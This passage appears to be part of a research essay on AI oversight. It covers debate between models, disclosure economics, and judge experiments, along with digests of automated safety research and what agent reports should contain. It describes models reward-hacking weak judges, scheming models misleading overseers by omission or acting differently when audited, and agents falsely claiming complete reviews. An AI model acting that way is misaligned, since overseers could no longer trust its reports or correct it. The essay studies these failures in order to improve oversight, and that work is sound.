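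Debate works only if, for every wrongly reassuring report, the record contains a short passage that would change the overseer's mind and the opponent finds it. This is plausible when a system has a single fatal fault, but less so when it has a hundred small risks and no single passage is decisive.

Economists have studied when opposed sources leave a reader better informed. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, describe a simple benchmark in which two opposed sources both know the facts and can freely prove them, and the reader ends up fully informed. When sources can lie but lose more by telling bigger lies, adding an opposed source helps the reader if that source loses enough by lying. Otherwise, the added source may introduce distortions. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), two advocates each disclose only the evidence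 that favours their side, and the result can be misleading even though every disclosed item is true.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, consider two sources who hold different evidence and can hide it but can't falsify it. If hiding evidence is costly, each source reveals more when there is a second source, because the other's evidence tends to pull the reader back towards the truth, which leaves less to gain from hiding. If revealing evidence is costly, each source reveals less and relies on the other to correct the reader's impression. The reader can then be worse off with two sources than with one, even if the sources want opposite decisions. Debate designers should therefore penalise concealment and make evidence easy to present. Strict word limits work somewhat against this, because including one fact leaves less room for others.

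Experiments with human judges are encouraging, but the gains are modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate helped people judge disputed factual claims. Its debaters had to give a source for each piece of evidence and were told to look for sources that would counter the opponent. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four judgements in ten wrong. With a single adviser who argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people read these debates and about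 80 had the single adviser, so the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

Using a single adviser is the scheme that most resembles reading an ordinary report. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with this adviser than with a debate. When people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have pointed out.

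Results with model judges depend more on the conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judges' macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairs where debate didn't help, judges became much less likely to check the answer themselves after hearing from a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so an overseer may not need a long exchange.

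In these tests the judge could see everything it needed to check the answer, unlike an overseer who hasn't opened the record. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did better in earlier experiments where the judge couldn't see the source text, and that part of the advantage probably came from debaters telling the judge about evidence it couldn't see. An overseer with only a report also needs to be told about evidence in the record that the report leaves out.

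Judges can also reward the wrong things. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models debate which suspect in a story is guilty, and the judge hasn't read the story. The debaters open with facts that favour their own side and can't introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so a missing fact that the opponent notices only during rebuttal would stay out of the debate.

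*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell during training. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

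This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can prevent the critic from explaining a flaw properly. A critique under this limit is another compressed report, so the judge may never learn of a fault that takes 500 words to explain.

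### Digests of automated research

When deciding whether to deploy a new model, AI companies may eventually have to rely on research done by earlier models, with far too much of it for anyone to read. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such research could make a dangerous model look safe even if the agents doing it don't intend to deceive anyone. They focus on whether the new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own.

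A digest of this research can support a deployment decision only if the findings themselves are sound, since even an accurate summary repeats a study's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining mistakes to be hard to find, because training on human approval removes only the ones that reviewers notice. In most fields later work exposes such mistakes, but here people might discover them only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

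The digest also has to show which findings could be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the new model isn't scheming but all depend on one theory of how models behave. Suppose the prior chance of scheming is 20%. If the theory is right, each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result for a safe model and a 40% chance for a scheming one. Ten favourable results would then reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that a scheming model is therefore as likely as a safe one to get favourable results, the same ten results leave the chance of scheming at 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it. A digest that reports "ten independent studies found no sign of scheming" could therefore lead an overseer to underestimate the chance of scheming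 by a factor of 100, even though each study's result is correct.

Having a model select a few key papers doesn't avoid this problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the overseer then has to trust the model's judgement about which papers matter most. They instead propose testing a "compactification", a small number of new research outputs that an agent writes to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A separate agent reads only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The compactification scores higher when those predictions are more accurate.

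Such a test would catch a digest that leaves out whole areas of research, but it could easily pass one that omits the single result that should stop a deployment. If 999 studies find no danger and one does, a reader whose digest omits the exception can still predict 99.9% of the conclusions. Like the counts of decision flips discussed earlier, the score needs to give more weight to conclusions that would change the decision. It also can't detect errors in the research itself, because it only measures how well the digest matches the research.

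Finally, the writer must not be trying to mislead, and the overseer must be able to follow the argument. A scheming writer could mislead by omission, and the audits described above would help only if it behaved the same way in audited cases as when the decision mattered.

The scheme depends on condensing a body of research into something a person can read without losing any finding or shared assumption that could reverse the decision. No experiment has yet shown that this is possible. In the invented-language experiment, a short summary helped a weaker reader, but the summariser had no stake in the result and the researchers knew the correct answers. Even the best research agents in the tests described earlier overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. For now, an overseer could reasonably use a digest to choose which studies to examine or as a reason to delay deployment, but the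 evidence doesn't justify deploying a model because its digest is reassuring.

### What a report specification should contain

Whoever commissions reports can avoid some of these failures by specifying in advance what each report must contain. The specification should start with the decisions the report will serve and how bad each mistake would be. Without these, the writer can't tell which records are safe to pool. For the running example, the specification would name both decisions and state that letting dangerous work continue is ten times as bad as stopping safe work. If the overseer expects questions that nobody can list yet, the specification should also require the record to stay available.

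Decisions 1 and 2 together require the report to give separate signals for fine, fixable and dangerous work. These words need definitions that different readers would apply in the same way. Schwettmann describes a tool called Docent that turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattery, into a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains it. Experts can then correct the procedure before anyone relies on it. The definition of "dangerous" should be made detailed and corrected by experts in the same way.

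The report should separate what the agent checked and found sound from what it didn't check. Ordinary software should list the files opened and tests run, since agents often claim to have done complete reviews when they haven't. A detector of unfaithful reports can compare the remaining claims with the log. If several models write candidate reports, auditing their disagreements can help in choosing between them.

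The report should express uncertainty as counts or probabilities, not just as a general warning that it may contain mistakes. The overseer can then combine the report with other evidence and apply a different threshold if the losses from a wrong decision change. The report should also name any assumption, test or data source that several of its findings share.

Every statement that could change a decision should link to the passage that supports it, and to any passage that counts against it. A statement that something is absent should link to the search that failed to find it. Passi and Singh argue that people need "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning the few details that let them recognise a failure in time to act. A link to a 7,000-word log would technically meet the specification but wouldn't help much.

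A report written to this specification can still be short. For example:

> The checks found a fixable fault but did not rule out danger. Two of 214 tests failed, both on date formats (log lines 1,840–1,862). The agent changed 14 files. A second model reviewed 12 and found no danger in them. Nobody has reviewed the other two, which control backups. All the tests used a copy of the database, so none shows how the change affects live data.

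For Decision 1, the overseer can send the work back without reading further. For Decision 2, the overseer should pause the agent and open the two backup files, because the report contains no evidence about them and a mistake there could do the most harm.
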